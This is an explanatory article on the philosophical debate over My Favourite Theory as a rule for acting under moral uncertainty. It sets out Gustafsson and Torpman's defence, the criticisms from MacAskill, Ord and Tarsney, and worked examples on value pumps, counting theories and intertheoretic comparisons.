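# Criticism of Gustafsson and Torpman's "My Favourite Theory" by MacAskill, Ord and others

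## What does My Favourite Theory say, and why did Gustafsson and Torpman defend it?

My Favourite Theory is the principle that a person who is unsure which moral theory is true should act on the one they find most credible, regardless of what the other theories they take seriously imply. *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014), by Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, is its most developed defence. Its best-known critics, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, set out their objections in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) and again, with Krister Bykvist, in the book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Gustafsson has since given up the view, but for a different reason from theirs.

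### Being unsure what morality requires

In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Alice has £20 to spend. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant, or she could pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about what the money would do, but she doesn't know whether she must give it away or may spend it on dinner, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. This is moral uncertainty, which means having some confidence in more than one moral theory even when you know all the relevant non-moral facts.

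In this debate, credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Alice might have 70% credence in a theory on which she may keep the money and 30% in one on which she must give it away. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given moral theory. Some theories only rank options, while others also imply how much more choiceworthy one option is than another. For most purposes, the critics treat an option as permissible on a theory when no available alternative is more choiceworthy on it.

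An option is appropriate if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same credences and the same options would choose it. Gustafsson and Torpman call such a choice "morally conscientious" instead. What is appropriate can differ from what is in fact right. In an example from MacAskill and Ord, Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto, and would enjoy them equally. She is fairly sure that animal welfare has no moral value, but she also finds the opposite view plausible. Even if she is correct and there is nothing wrong with the foie gras, ordering it still seems a mistake given her doubts, since the risotto is at least as good on both views and better on one. Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman have questioned whether there are any norms about what is appropriate in this sense, but both sides in the dispute over My Favourite Theory assume that there are.

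### The simple version

According to the simple form of My Favourite Theory, which Gustafsson restates in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), an option is a morally conscientious choice if and only if some moral theory permits it and the person has no greater credence in any other theory. He thinks many people already proceed this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to live by that theory.

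*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), by Toby Newberry and Ord, includes the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, which permits only the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence in a version that also counts pigs but treats the welfare of clams as negligible, which permits only the linguine, and 10% in a version that counts all animals, which permits only the curry. The remaining 20% is in a prohibition on eating pork, which permits either the linguine or the curry. Under My Favourite Theory, she should order the pie. She needs to consult only the theory in which she has the most credence, and Newberry and Ord, who go on to criticise the view, grant that it is "admirably easy to apply".

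Edward Gracely had argued for the idea before 2014, in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories* (1996). He asked whether caution should stop someone from taking an action that the most plausible ethical system modestly supports and a less plausible system strongly condemns. Gracely answered that different systems conceive of ethics so differently that nobody can validly compare the modest support with the strong condemnation, and that one should therefore act on the most defensible system. The name "My Favourite Theory", which Gustafsson regards as disparaging, came from Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000).

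### Consistency without comparison

Gracely's case rested on the impossibility of comparing theories. Gustafsson and Torpman added a second consideration, consistency over time. Their main argument is that My Favourite Theory yields consistent choices over time without intertheoretic comparisons, which are claims that a difference between options on one moral theory matters more than, less than or as much as a difference on another. They argue that each of its main rivals lacks one of these merits.

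The rival that needs comparisons is Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness, the view that MacAskill and Ord favour. To apply it, one multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory, adds up the products, and chooses the option with the highest total:

$$EC(A) = \sum_i C(T_i) \times CW_i(A)$$

Here $C(T_i)$ is the credence in theory $T_i$, and $CW_i(A)$ is the choiceworthiness of option A according to that theory. The sum is meaningless unless choiceworthiness is measured in the same unit across theories, and Gustafsson and Torpman doubt that anyone can choose such a unit non-arbitrarily.

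Under My Favourite Theory, a person whose credences stay fixed follows the same theory in every choice, so their choices will be coherent if that theory ranks the options coherently. If the theory generates incoherent choices, its follower will make them too, but Gustafsson blames the theory for this, not the principle of following it. The explanation also works only while credences remain fixed. Someone who is persuaded by a good argument about ethics may acquire a new favourite theory and reverse an earlier decision. Gustafsson's 2022 argument depends on a case in which credences shift, although such a reversal looks harmless.

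### The option that is 80% likely to be wrong

My Favourite Theory looks much less attractive when a person's credence is widely spread. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 in one theory and 0.1 in each of eight others. The first theory requires one option, while the other eight forbid it and require the alternative. My Favourite Theory requires the person to follow the first theory, and so to do something they think is 80% likely to be wrong.

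Most people will feel that the person should go with the eight. The natural way to turn that feeling into a principle is to choose the option most likely to be right, adding up credence across all the theories that permit it. Gustafsson and Torpman called this view My Favourite Option, as Christian Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and MacAskill note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Unlike My Favourite Theory, it implies that Kira should order the linguine, because the theories that permit it together have 50% of her credence, against 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry.

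The two principles can diverge only when no theory has more than half of the person's credence, or when the favourite theory permits more than one option. Otherwise, the one option that the favourite theory permits must also be the option most likely to be right. The dispute is therefore about people who don't give any one theory more than half of their credence, and that may well be most people who have thought about the matter.

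Counting by option has its own problem, however. Gustafsson and Torpman argue that My Favourite Option is vulnerable to a value pump, the moral analogue of a money pump. A value pump is a series of choices, each recommended by a principle, that ends in an option worse than the starting one on every theory the person takes seriously. Three theories are enough to build one. The version below comes from MacAskill and Ord, who also use it against My Favourite Option. It lists four options from most to least choiceworthy on each theory, and the person choosing is called Ursula.

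| Theory | Ursula's credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 33% | A, then A′, then C, then B |
| T2 | 33% | C, then B, then A, then A′ |
| T3 | 34% | B, then A, then A′, then C |

Ursula starts with A and is offered B in exchange. B is better according to T2 and T3, which together have 67% of her credence, so My Favourite Option recommends the swap. She is then offered C for B, and she swaps again because C is better according to T1 and T2, which together have 66%. Finally, she is offered A′ for C, and she accepts because A′ is better according to T1 and T3. But all three theories rank A′ directly below A. Ursula did what was most likely to be right at each step, and she has ended up with something she is certain is worse than A.

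If she had followed My Favourite Theory, she would have acted on T3 throughout, because her credence in it was highest by one percentage point. She would have exchanged A for B, which T3 ranks highest, and then refused every other exchange.

Ursula might hope to escape by looking ahead. If she knows which three offers are coming, she can foresee that she would give up C for A′ at the end, so her second choice is really between keeping B and ending with A′. B is better than A′ on T2 and T3. She therefore accepts the first swap and turns down the second, and comes to no certain harm. MacAskill, in *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), his doctoral thesis, shows why this is not a general escape, using a construction due to the philosopher Włodek Rabinowicz. Let the trader be persistent, so that a refused offer comes round again, over three rounds in all. Now reason back from the end:

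- In the last round Ursula will accept whatever swap is on the table: B if she holds A, C if she holds B, A′ if she holds C.
- In the second round, if she already holds B, accepting leads to A′ and refusing leads to C, and A′ beats C. If she still holds A, accepting leads to C and refusing leads to B, and C beats B.
- In the first round, then, accepting leads to A′ and refusing leads to C. A′ beats C, so she accepts.

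Ursula now sees the whole sequence in advance and still ends up with A′.

Philosophers disagree about how much this counts against My Favourite Option. In the thesis, MacAskill called it a problem, "though perhaps not a fatal problem". By 2020, MacAskill and colleagues were calling money-pump arguments "of dubious cogency" while defending their own voting rule against the worry that it, too, could lead to cyclic choices. They cited Arif Ahmed's work on why agents with cyclic preferences need not be exploitable. Gustafsson replies that a very minimal form of backward reasoning defeats Ahmed's proposal. If vulnerability to value pumps doesn't count against a principle, the 2014 paper's main reason for preferring My Favourite Theory to My Favourite Option fails, and defenders of My Favourite Theory need another answer to the nine-theory case.

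### Two repairs

The simple version has two further faults, which MacAskill and Ord regard as "bugs for the view, rather than fundamental objections".

One concerns ties for first place. John divides his credence evenly between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. Picking one at random seems arbitrary. But if John may do anything that either view permits, he may follow the radical view on Wednesday by trying to sabotage an abortion clinic and the pro-choice view on Thursday by punishing himself for it, which is a bizarre way to act.

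The other fault is a conflict with a principle called Dominance. If one option is more choiceworthy than another on some of the theories in which a person has credence, and equally choiceworthy on all the rest, then by Dominance it is the more appropriate of the two. The simple version violates this whenever the favourite theory is indifferent:

| Option | T1 (40%) | T2 (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Permissible | Permissible |
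| B | Impermissible | Permissible |

T2 is the favourite theory and permits both options, so A and B are equally appropriate under the simple version of My Favourite Theory. But A is certain to be permissible, while B has a 40% chance of being wrong and gains nothing. Jane's dinner has the same structure, with the foie gras as B.

In the second half of the 2014 paper Gustafsson and Torpman replace the simple version with a longer one. As MacAskill and colleagues translate it, an option A is appropriate for a person exactly when two conditions hold:

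1. Some theory permits A, where (a) the person finds no other theory more credible than this one, and (b) among the theories that share first place, this is not the one the person has violated most recently.
2. There is no alternative B and no theory T such that (a) T requires B and not A, while (b) no theory at least as credible as T requires A and not B.

Condition 1(b) resolves John's case. If he sabotages the clinic on Wednesday, he violates the pro-choice view. On Thursday that view is the one he has violated most recently, so it can no longer make any of his acts permissible. The radical view applies instead, and it gives him no reason to punish himself. The condition matters only when each of the tied views requires what the other forbids. If the radical view merely allowed the sabotage and the pro-choice view forbade it, condition 2 would already rule out the sabotage.

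With this repair, the theory's verdict depends partly on what a person has done before. If John had not sabotaged the clinic on Wednesday, when the radical view required it, the pro-choice view would determine what he should do on Thursday. Two people with the same credences and options can therefore get different verdicts.

Condition 2 deals with Dominance. In the table, T1 requires A and not B, and no theory at least as credible as T1 requires B and not A, since T2 permits both. B therefore fails the condition and A passes. In effect, the theories apply in order of credibility. If the favourite theory permits every option, the choice depends on the second most credible theory, and if that one also permits every option, on the third.

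These amendments deal with the counterexamples, but they make the view somewhat less simple, and simplicity had been much of its appeal. MacAskill and colleagues report in a footnote that all the amendments answered criticisms they had made in unpublished work or in conversation.

### The order of events

That footnote helps establish the chronology, which the publication dates obscure. MacAskill submitted the thesis in February 2014, citing Gustafsson and Torpman's paper as forthcoming, and the paper appeared in *Pacific Philosophical Quarterly* later that year. The thesis already contains the case of John, the Dominance table, the amended version of the view and Ursula's trades. It also contains the objection that the verdict depends on how one counts moral theories, which MacAskill credits to Ord. MacAskill and Ord's article, which reuses much of this material, came out online in 2018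 and in *Noûs* in 2020, the same year as their book with Bykvist.

In a second paper, published in 2022, Gustafsson returns to the simple version, because the new argument involves no ties and the amendments make no difference to it. Gustafsson argues that when a person's credences are about to change, following My Favourite Theory can mean following a plan that has lower expected moral value than another available plan, according to every theory the person takes seriously. This is a milder failure than Ursula's, because her loss is certain, not just expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore rates My Favourite Option's trouble with sequences of choices as worse. Gustafsson still rejects My Favourite Theory, but maintains that the other common objections to it, including the one about counting theories, "aren't very worrying".

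## Does the verdict depend on how moral theories are counted?

Under My Favourite Theory, a person follows a single moral theory, so the verdict depends on what counts as one theory. MacAskill and Ord think this creates a dilemma that "sinks the view". If its defenders don't say how to count theories, a trivial distinction can reverse what a person should do. If they adopt the rule that Gustafsson and Torpman propose, most people will have to follow a theory they think is almost certainly false.

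### Splitting a theory in two

Sophie can kill one person to save ten, or refrain. She has 40% credence in a form of non-consequentialism that forbids the killing and 60% in hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires whatever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and so requires the killing. She then learns that what she took to be one utilitarian theory is really two. They differ slightly, but both require the killing, and she finds them equally plausible.

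| | Non-consequentialism | Utilitarianism | Verdict of My Favourite Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 60% | Kill one to save ten |
| After | 40% | 30% and 30% | Refrain |

Sophie is still 60% confident that killing is right, but under My Favourite Theory she should now refrain. If she then discovers that her non-consequentialism also comes in two versions, and has 20% confidence in each, the utilitarian theories lead again and she should kill. Plurality elections have the same defect, since two similar candidates can split their supporters and lose to a third whom most voters oppose.

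Principles that add across theories don't have this problem. Under My Favourite Option, the killing gets 60% before the split and 30% plus 30% after it. The same is true of Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness. If killing is more choiceworthy than refraining by an amount $d$ on both versions of utilitarianism, their contribution to the total stays the same:

$$0.6 \times d = 0.3 \times d + 0.3 \times d$$

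In his thesis, MacAskill called the reversal "crazily arbitrary". In a later article, he and Ord concluded more cautiously that My Favourite Theory needs a canonical way of telling theories apart.

### A rule for counting

Gustafsson and Torpman had already offered a principle for counting theories. Two theories count as one if you are certain that they will never disagree about any choice you face, and as two otherwise. Gustafsson later named this the Principle of Fine-Grained Individuation.

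If Sophie is certain that the two forms of utilitarianism will never differ on any choice she faces, they count as one theory with 60% of her credence, and learning of the distinction doesn't change the verdict. If she thinks they might differ, her 60% was already split between two theories. So the verdict no longer depends on how she describes her beliefs, and the critics concede that this removes the arbitrariness.

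The demand for certainty is very strict, since a one-in-a-million chance of disagreement is enough to make two theories out of one. But a laxer standard wouldn't sort theories into groups. If two theories counted as one whenever they were almost certain to agree, each theory in a long chain could be the same as its neighbour, while the theories at the two ends disagreed often. Certainty avoids this problem, because if you are certain that the first theory will always agree with the second, and the second with the third, you can be certain that the first will always agree with the third. The drawback is that a choice Sophie makes today can depend on a disagreement that she will probably never encounter.

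### Ninety-eight kinds of prioritarianism

The critics' second case involves prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. A utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being. A prioritarian first applies a weighting function that makes each extra unit count for less as a person's well-being rises, and then adds up the results. Taking square roots is one such function and taking cube roots is another. Suppose that two people's well-being depends on a choice between an unequal distribution and an equal one:

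| Well-being of the two people | Sum | Sum of square roots | Sum of cube roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: 100 and 4 | 104 | 12 | 6.2 |
| First choice: 49 and 49 | 98 | 14 | 7.3 |
| Second choice: 100 and 16 | 116 | 14 | 7.2 |
| Second choice: 48 and 48 | 96 | 13.9 | 7.3 |

In the first choice both kinds of prioritarian prefer the equal distribution. In the second they disagree, although only just.

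Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit, unequally distributed, and a slightly smaller one, equally distributed. She is almost certain that prioritarianism is true, but unsure of the exact shape of its weighting function. She has 1% credence in each of 98 versions, all of which require the equal distribution here, and 2% in utilitarianism, which requires the unequal one. Because the versions differ in their verdicts on a few rare cases that she might someday face, the fine-grained principle counts them as 98 theories. Utilitarianism is therefore her favourite theory, and she should choose the unequal distribution despite being 98% sure that it is wrong. The amendments that Gustafsson and Torpman added for ties and for Dominance make no difference, because there is no tie for first place and utilitarianism isn't indifferent between the two distributions.

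Under the fine-grained principle, nearly everyone is in something like Tracy's position, so a defender can no longer dismiss the problem as contrived, as they could with the similar case of the nine theories. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, describes someone with 99% credence that some form of commonsense morality is correct and 1% in classical utilitarianism. This person is unsure exactly how wrong it is to break a promise, at what point in a pregnancy abortion becomes wrong, and whether their obligations to their children are twice or five times as strong as those to distant strangers. Each complete set of answers is a separate theory. Seven independent yes-or-no questions produce 128 sets, and if the person is evenly torn on every question, each set gets less than 0.8% of their credence. Classical utilitarianism leaves no such questions open, so it keeps its full 1% and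 determines what they should do, even when every version of commonsense morality they take seriously tells them to do the opposite.

This weakens two of the view's attractions, its familiarity and its ease of use. Both apply to theories in the everyday sense, in which "Kantian" covers a large family of positions. Under the fine-grained principle, a convinced Kantian who is unsure of the details may have to act as a utilitarian.

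Many people don't have credences in complete moral theories. As an anonymous reviewer pointed out to MacAskill and Ord, they are more likely to have credences in partial theories, or in single claims such as "eating meat is wrong". Someone who is 70% confident in that claim can apply My Favourite Option when choosing dinner. To apply My Favourite Theory, they would first have to divide the 70% among all the complete theories on which eating meat is wrong.

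In a footnote to their book, MacAskill and colleagues add that Gustafsson and Torpman's version is "not action-guiding". One reason to believe in norms about moral uncertainty is that the advice to do what is right doesn't help someone who can't tell what is right. If My Favourite Theory doesn't help either, they see little reason to prefer it to the position of Weatherson and Harman.

This complaint is weaker than it looks, because the critics' own view, Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness, also needs a common scale and is even more demanding. But their view is less sensitive to how theories are divided. A person can group versions of a theory that assign the same values to the options at hand without changing those options' expected choiceworthiness, whereas under My Favourite Theory, grouping them can reverse the verdict. MacAskill and Ord make use of their view's flexibility when they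 let the "theories" in their framework stand for partial theories or single considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting someone die.

### What is wrong with acting on a 2% theory?

Gustafsson replies that the objection from Tracy's case depends on an unstated assumption. The critic may think that Tracy should choose the equal distribution because it is the option most likely to be right, but that principle is My Favourite Option, which led Ursula into a certain loss. Or the critic may think that the 98 versions belong together and should count as one theory. In that case, there is a non-arbitrary way of counting theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it in place of the fine-grained principle.

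Adopting it is harder than Gustafsson suggests. The versions may seem to belong together only because they agree about Tracy's choice. But if theories counted as one whenever they agreed about the choice at hand, and each theory permitted a single option, following the group with the most total credence would mean choosing the option most likely to be right. My Favourite Theory would then be the same as its rival. If the grouping instead stayed the same for every choice, with all forms of prioritarianism in one family, members of the family would sometimes disagree, as the two kinds of prioritarian did over 100 and 16. My Favourite Theory would then need a further rule for cases where the favourite family is divided.

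A critic could also reject both assumptions and object only to letting a theory with minuscule credence decide. Gustafsson answers that this is just a weaker form of My Favourite Option and leads to the same cycles. He compares it to voting, where requiring a supermajority produces the same paradoxes as simple majority rule, although less often. Four theories are enough to show how a cycle can survive a higher threshold:

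| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 25% | A, B, C, D |
| T2 | 25% | B, C, D, A |
| T3 | 25% | C, D, A, B |
| T4 | 25% | D, A, B, C |

D is better than A on every theory except T1. C is better than D on every theory except T4, B is better than C on every theory except T3, and A is better than B on every theory except T2. Someone who starts with A can therefore swap it for D, then C, then B, then A again, and be 75% confident at each step that the swap is an improvement. With $n$ equally credible theories and $n$ options rotated in this way, the credence in favour of each swap is

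$$\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Suppose the rule for choosing between two options is always to take one that is at least 98% likely to be right. This threshold is just low enough to cover Tracy's case. The fraction reaches 98% when $n$ is 50, so the rule leads to a cycle for someone who has 2% credence in each of 50 theories and 50 options to trade. If the last swap is for a slightly worse copy of the first option, ranked directly below it on every theory, the person is certain to end up worse off.

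A theory with a consistent ranking can't favour every swap in a cycle, so each theory must oppose at least one. The credences against the swaps must therefore add up to at least 100% over the cycle. If no swap has more than 2% against it, there must be at least 50 swaps. The same reasoning applies to any threshold below 100%, and higher thresholds require longer cycles.

Gustafsson is therefore right that a threshold doesn't eliminate cycles. If one possible cycle is enough to refute a principle, this one refutes the 98% rule. But the practical danger is remote, because it requires credence spread evenly over 50 theories whose rankings rotate perfectly, and a trader who makes 50 offers in the right order. Tracy's 98 prioritarian theories rank nearly everything the same way. The fine-grained version of My Favourite Theory, however, could require her every day to follow a theory in which she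 has only 2% credence.

Gustafsson made a related argument in an unpublished paper, suggesting that the objection relies on a general ban on almost certain wrongdoing. Under this ban, a morally conscientious person never does what they are almost certain is wrong when they are almost certain that an alternative is right. MacAskill and colleagues reply that they don't rely on this ban, which is inconsistent with their own view, Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness. Suppose that theories with 98% of a person's credence favour one option by 1 unit of choiceworthiness, while a theory with 2% favours the other by 100 units. The improbable theory contributes 0.02 × 100 = 2 units to the comparison and the rest contribute 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness recommends the second option, even though it is almost certainly wrong.

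The reply is sound, though limited. A judgement about one case can count against a principle even if it doesn't follow from a rule that covers every case. Tracy's case also lacks the feature that would make the ban implausible, which is a known difference in stakes. The critics assume, as Gustafsson and Torpman do, that nobody can say whether more is at stake in her choice according to utilitarianism than according to prioritarianism.

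But that assumption also prevents the critics from using Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness to explain why Tracy should choose the equal distribution. For theories that only rank options, they recommend the Borda Rule. On each theory, it scores an option by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, then adds up these scores, weighted by credence. When there are only two options and no theory ranks them equally, the rule always favours the one more likely to be right. In Tracy's case, it gives the equal distribution 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 and the unequal one −0.96. It would also have recommended all three of Ursula's swaps. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their account can lead to intransitive choices across situations. They argue that whether a person should then end up with a dominated sequence of actions depends on whether she should look ahead, which they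 treat as a separate question. Since looking ahead doesn't protect Ursula from a persistent trader, this remains a problem for their account, but it doesn't make the verdict about Tracy more plausible.

Gustafsson also argues that the bias against prioritarianism may be justified. Prioritarianism has an arbitrary element, the shape of the weighting function, and people are unlikely to have much credence in any exact shape. He thinks arbitrariness is a drawback in a moral theory, so the bias isn't clearly a fault in My Favourite Theory. But Tracy has 98% credence in prioritarianism even though she knows about its arbitrary element. If arbitrariness is a reason to doubt a theory, her credence should already reflect it, and a second penalty in the rule for acting counts the same consideration twice. MacAskill and Ord make the same complaint about people who reject their view for being too demanding.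 The penalty also wrongly spares someone who dogmatically puts all of their 98% in the square-root version, which is just as arbitrary as the others.

### Grouping theories that can be compared

Tarsney describes a coarse-grained version of My Favourite Theory that adds the missing rule for families whose members disagree. A person sorts theories into the largest groups whose members can be compared with one another, finds the group in which they have most credence, and follows what that group recommends in aggregate. In the version that MacAskill and colleagues attribute to Gustafsson's unpublished paper, the person maximizes expected choiceworthiness within that group. Gustafsson still calls this My Favourite Theory because he considers comparable theories to be different specifications of a single theory.

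Tarsney thinks the content of two theories determines whether they are comparable. One theory might value only pleasure and another both pleasure and beauty, while both give exactly the same explanation of why pleasure matters. A unit of pleasure then has the same value on both theories, which puts them on a common scale. Sophie's two forms of utilitarianism are presumably comparable in this way, so they keep their combined 60% credence even when they are counted separately. Versions of commonsense morality that agree about a great many cases might also form a group, with up to 99% of the credence in Tarsney's example.

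Tracy's verdict depends on which of her theories can be compared:

- If the 98 versions of prioritarianism are comparable with each other but not with utilitarianism, their group has 98% of her credence and she should choose the equal distribution.
- If utilitarianism is comparable with them too, there is one group. She should choose the equal distribution unless the difference between the options on utilitarianism is more than 49 times the average difference on the prioritarian versions (0.98 ÷ 0.02).
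- If no two of the theories are comparable, each is a group of one. Utilitarianism leads with 2%, and she should choose the unequal distribution.

MacAskill and colleagues stipulate that none of the theories are comparable, so the original problem returns. The theories have no obvious common scale, although the stipulation can look contrived because theories that differ only in the shape of a curve seem to be among the best candidates for comparison. For example, one could assume that the square-root and cube-root versions assign the same value to a small benefit for someone whose well-being is 10, or one could assume this for someone whose well-being is 50. The two assumptions yield different exchange rates between the theories.

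The stipulation is also fair to defenders of My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson and Torpman defended the view partly because they doubted that anyone could set such rates non-arbitrarily. If a defender keeps that doubt, each theory forms its own group, and the coarse-grained version gives the same verdicts as the fine-grained one. If the defender gives it up, the groups grow, and once a single group includes every theory a person takes seriously, the view is identical to Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness.

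It is also odd for Tracy's choice to depend on comparability. All 98 versions favour the equal distribution, so any exchange rate between them would lead to the same recommendation. Yet on the coarse-grained view she should choose the equal distribution if there is such a rate and the unequal one if there isn't.

Tarsney considers the coarse-grained version an improvement on Gustafsson and Torpman's, but treats it as a fallback for cases where theories can't be compared. His main reservation is that it allows no compromise between groups of theories. If utilitarianism and Kantianism can't be compared, someone divided between them must follow the more credible group and disregard the other, even when many lives depend on the choice.

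## Is it a mistake to ignore how much is at stake?

Under My Favourite Theory, what you should do depends on how credible each moral theory is, but not on how much is at stake according to each. The verdict would be the same whether a less credible theory implied that a choice was trivial or a matter of life and death. The critics think this is a mistake and make the same complaint about My Favourite Option.

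### A slight wrong and a grave one

MacAskill and Ord begin with someone whose credence is almost evenly split:

| Option | T1 (51%) | T2 (49%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Permissible | Gravely wrong |
| B | Slightly wrong | Permissible |

Suppose option A seriously harms many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others, and option B leaves things as they are. On T1, there is no moral difference between doing harm and allowing it, so A is slightly better. On T2, the difference is important, and A is a grave wrong. (MacAskill and Ord swap the two labels when describing this case in both the article and the book, but the table makes their meaning clear.) My Favourite Theory requires A, which MacAskill and Ord call "morally reckless".

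In Gustafsson's example of a choice of this kind, A is worth 5 on T1 and 1 on T2, while B is worth 4 on both. The expected choiceworthiness of A is 0.51 × 5 + 0.49 × 1 = 3.04, and that of B is 4. Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness therefore favours B, as it would for anyone with less than 75% credence in T1.

In the critics' other case, Susan is a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. She is certain that she should maximize total welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

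| Option | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Value if chimpanzees don't count | Value if they count fully | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B: split the drug | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| C: all to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug falls 1 unit short of the best option on one theory and 2 units short on the other. Each alternative risks falling 50 units short. Splitting has the highest expected value for anyone whose credence that chimpanzees count fully is between about 2% and 96%. But My Favourite Theory rules out splitting whatever Susan's credences, because it isn't the best option on either theory. The longer version that Gustafsson and Torpman settled on also rules it out, since that version requires an option that a leading theory permits.

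Like moral uncertainty, ordinary factual uncertainty can lead a conscientious person to choose something she is certain is wrong, odd as that may seem. MacAskill and Ord show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor doesn't know which of two conditions a patient has. Each condition has a drug that would cure it completely but would kill a patient with the other. A third drug would almost cure either condition. The doctor should prescribe the third drug, despite being certain that it isn't the best one for this patient.

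### Should moral doubt be treated like other doubt?

MacAskill and Ord defend Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness only for theories that measure choiceworthiness in degrees and share a unit. In those cases, they argue, people should handle moral uncertainty the same way as factual uncertainty, by weighing probabilities against stakes. If a more risk-averse rule were correct for factual uncertainty, MacAskill and Ord would adopt it for moral uncertainty too.

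One apparent difference is that fundamental moral truths are necessary. A coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but a moral theory's objective chance of being true is either 0 or 1. MacAskill and Ord reply that mathematical truths are also necessary. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should have 10% credence that it is a 7, and should pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $10 if it is.

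Their other example is Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it is wrong to eat anything that is a person in the moral sense, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which attributes make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt required different methods of deciding, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat the chicken.

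This is a good argument for treating the two alike when there is a common scale. Sophie has one, because the possible wrong is the same whatever the source of her doubt.

### Whose units?

Gustafsson and Torpman reply that talk of "higher stakes" presupposes an intertheoretic comparison. In Gustafsson's numerical case, the options differ by three units on T2 and by one on T1, but these are units of different theories, so the larger number doesn't show that more is at stake on T2. If we multiply all of T1's values by ten, T1 still ranks every option, and every gamble between options, the same way. But A then has an expected choiceworthiness of 25.99 and B has 22.36, so the recommendation favours A instead of B. Without a reason to prefer one scale to the other, there is no fact about which theory has more at stake.

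Gustafsson adds that moral theories typically don't include an exchange rate between their own units of value and those of rival theories. For example, he compares total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, with average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the mean. In a population of eight billion, giving one person an extra unit of well-being raises the total by one and the average by one eight-billionth. If a unit of total well-being has the same value as a unit of average well-being, average utilitarianism will have almost no influence on most choices. Gustafsson thinks any other rate would be arbitrary and even less plausible.

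Gustafsson and Torpman rejected the main proposals for setting a rate. MacAskill and colleagues, who do believe in comparisons, reject the same proposals.

Ted Lockhart's rule gives every theory the same range in each choice, with 1 for its best option and 0 for its worst. When two theories disagree about two options, the stakes are equal by definition and the more credible theory always wins, so the rule doesn't help someone who objects to the 51% verdict. It also has strange effects when a person's views change. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that also counts animals, valuing each animal half as much as a human. The options are no creatures, 100 humans, or 100 humans and 800 animals. Their natural values are 0, 100 and 100 on the first theory and 0, 100 and 500 on the second. Giving both theories the same range shrinks the second set to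 0, 20 and 100, so recognising the value of animals makes each human worth a fifth as much.

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested measuring differences in choiceworthiness by blame, so that two differences are equal if the person would be equally disposed to blame someone for each. But how readily people blame others depends partly on temperament. The measure could instead be how much they ought to blame others, but under utilitarianism that depends on the effects of blaming, which may have little to do with how wrong the act was.

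Jacob Ross and Sepielli also proposed looking for common ground, meaning a pair of options whose difference in value is the same on both theories. That difference can then serve as a shared unit. Gustafsson and Torpman's counterexample involves three theories. Suppose that T1 and T2 share a difference that measures one unit on T1 and two on T2. T2 and T3 share another, which measures one unit on T2 and two on T3. T3 and T1 share a third, which measures one unit on T3 and two on T1. If $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are the values of one unit on each theory, then

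$$u_1 = 2u_2 = 4u_3 = 8u_1$$

A quantity can equal eight times itself only if it is zero, so every unit is worth nothing, and no difference between options matters on any of the theories.

### The easy cases

MacAskill and Ord concede that no existing account of intertheoretic comparisons is completely plausible, and that some pairs of theories, perhaps including total and average utilitarianism, can't be compared. But they think other comparisons are obvious. For example, Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor, and that failing to do so is as bad as walking past a drowning child. His view otherwise matches common-sense morality, including on how wrong it is to steal. It seems plain that giving to Oxfam matters more on Singer's view than on the common-sense one. Utilitarianism can likewise be compared with a variant that counts everyone's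 well-being except Richard Nixon's, because the two theories agree about the value of everyone else's well-being, which gives them a common scale.

The three-theory counterexample shows that not every apparent agreement between theories can set an exchange rate, because some agreements conflict. It doesn't undermine these comparisons, because the two forms of utilitarianism agree about every choice that doesn't affect Nixon, and all of those choices yield the same rate. A sceptic could still say that the rate is only a convenient convention, or that the remark about Oxfam just reflects how high giving ranks among a person's duties on each view. MacAskill and colleagues answer that ranks alone wouldn't explain why weighing stakes against credences seems so reasonable. This won't persuade someone who doubts that it is reasonable, but that person has to reject a very ordinary judgement.

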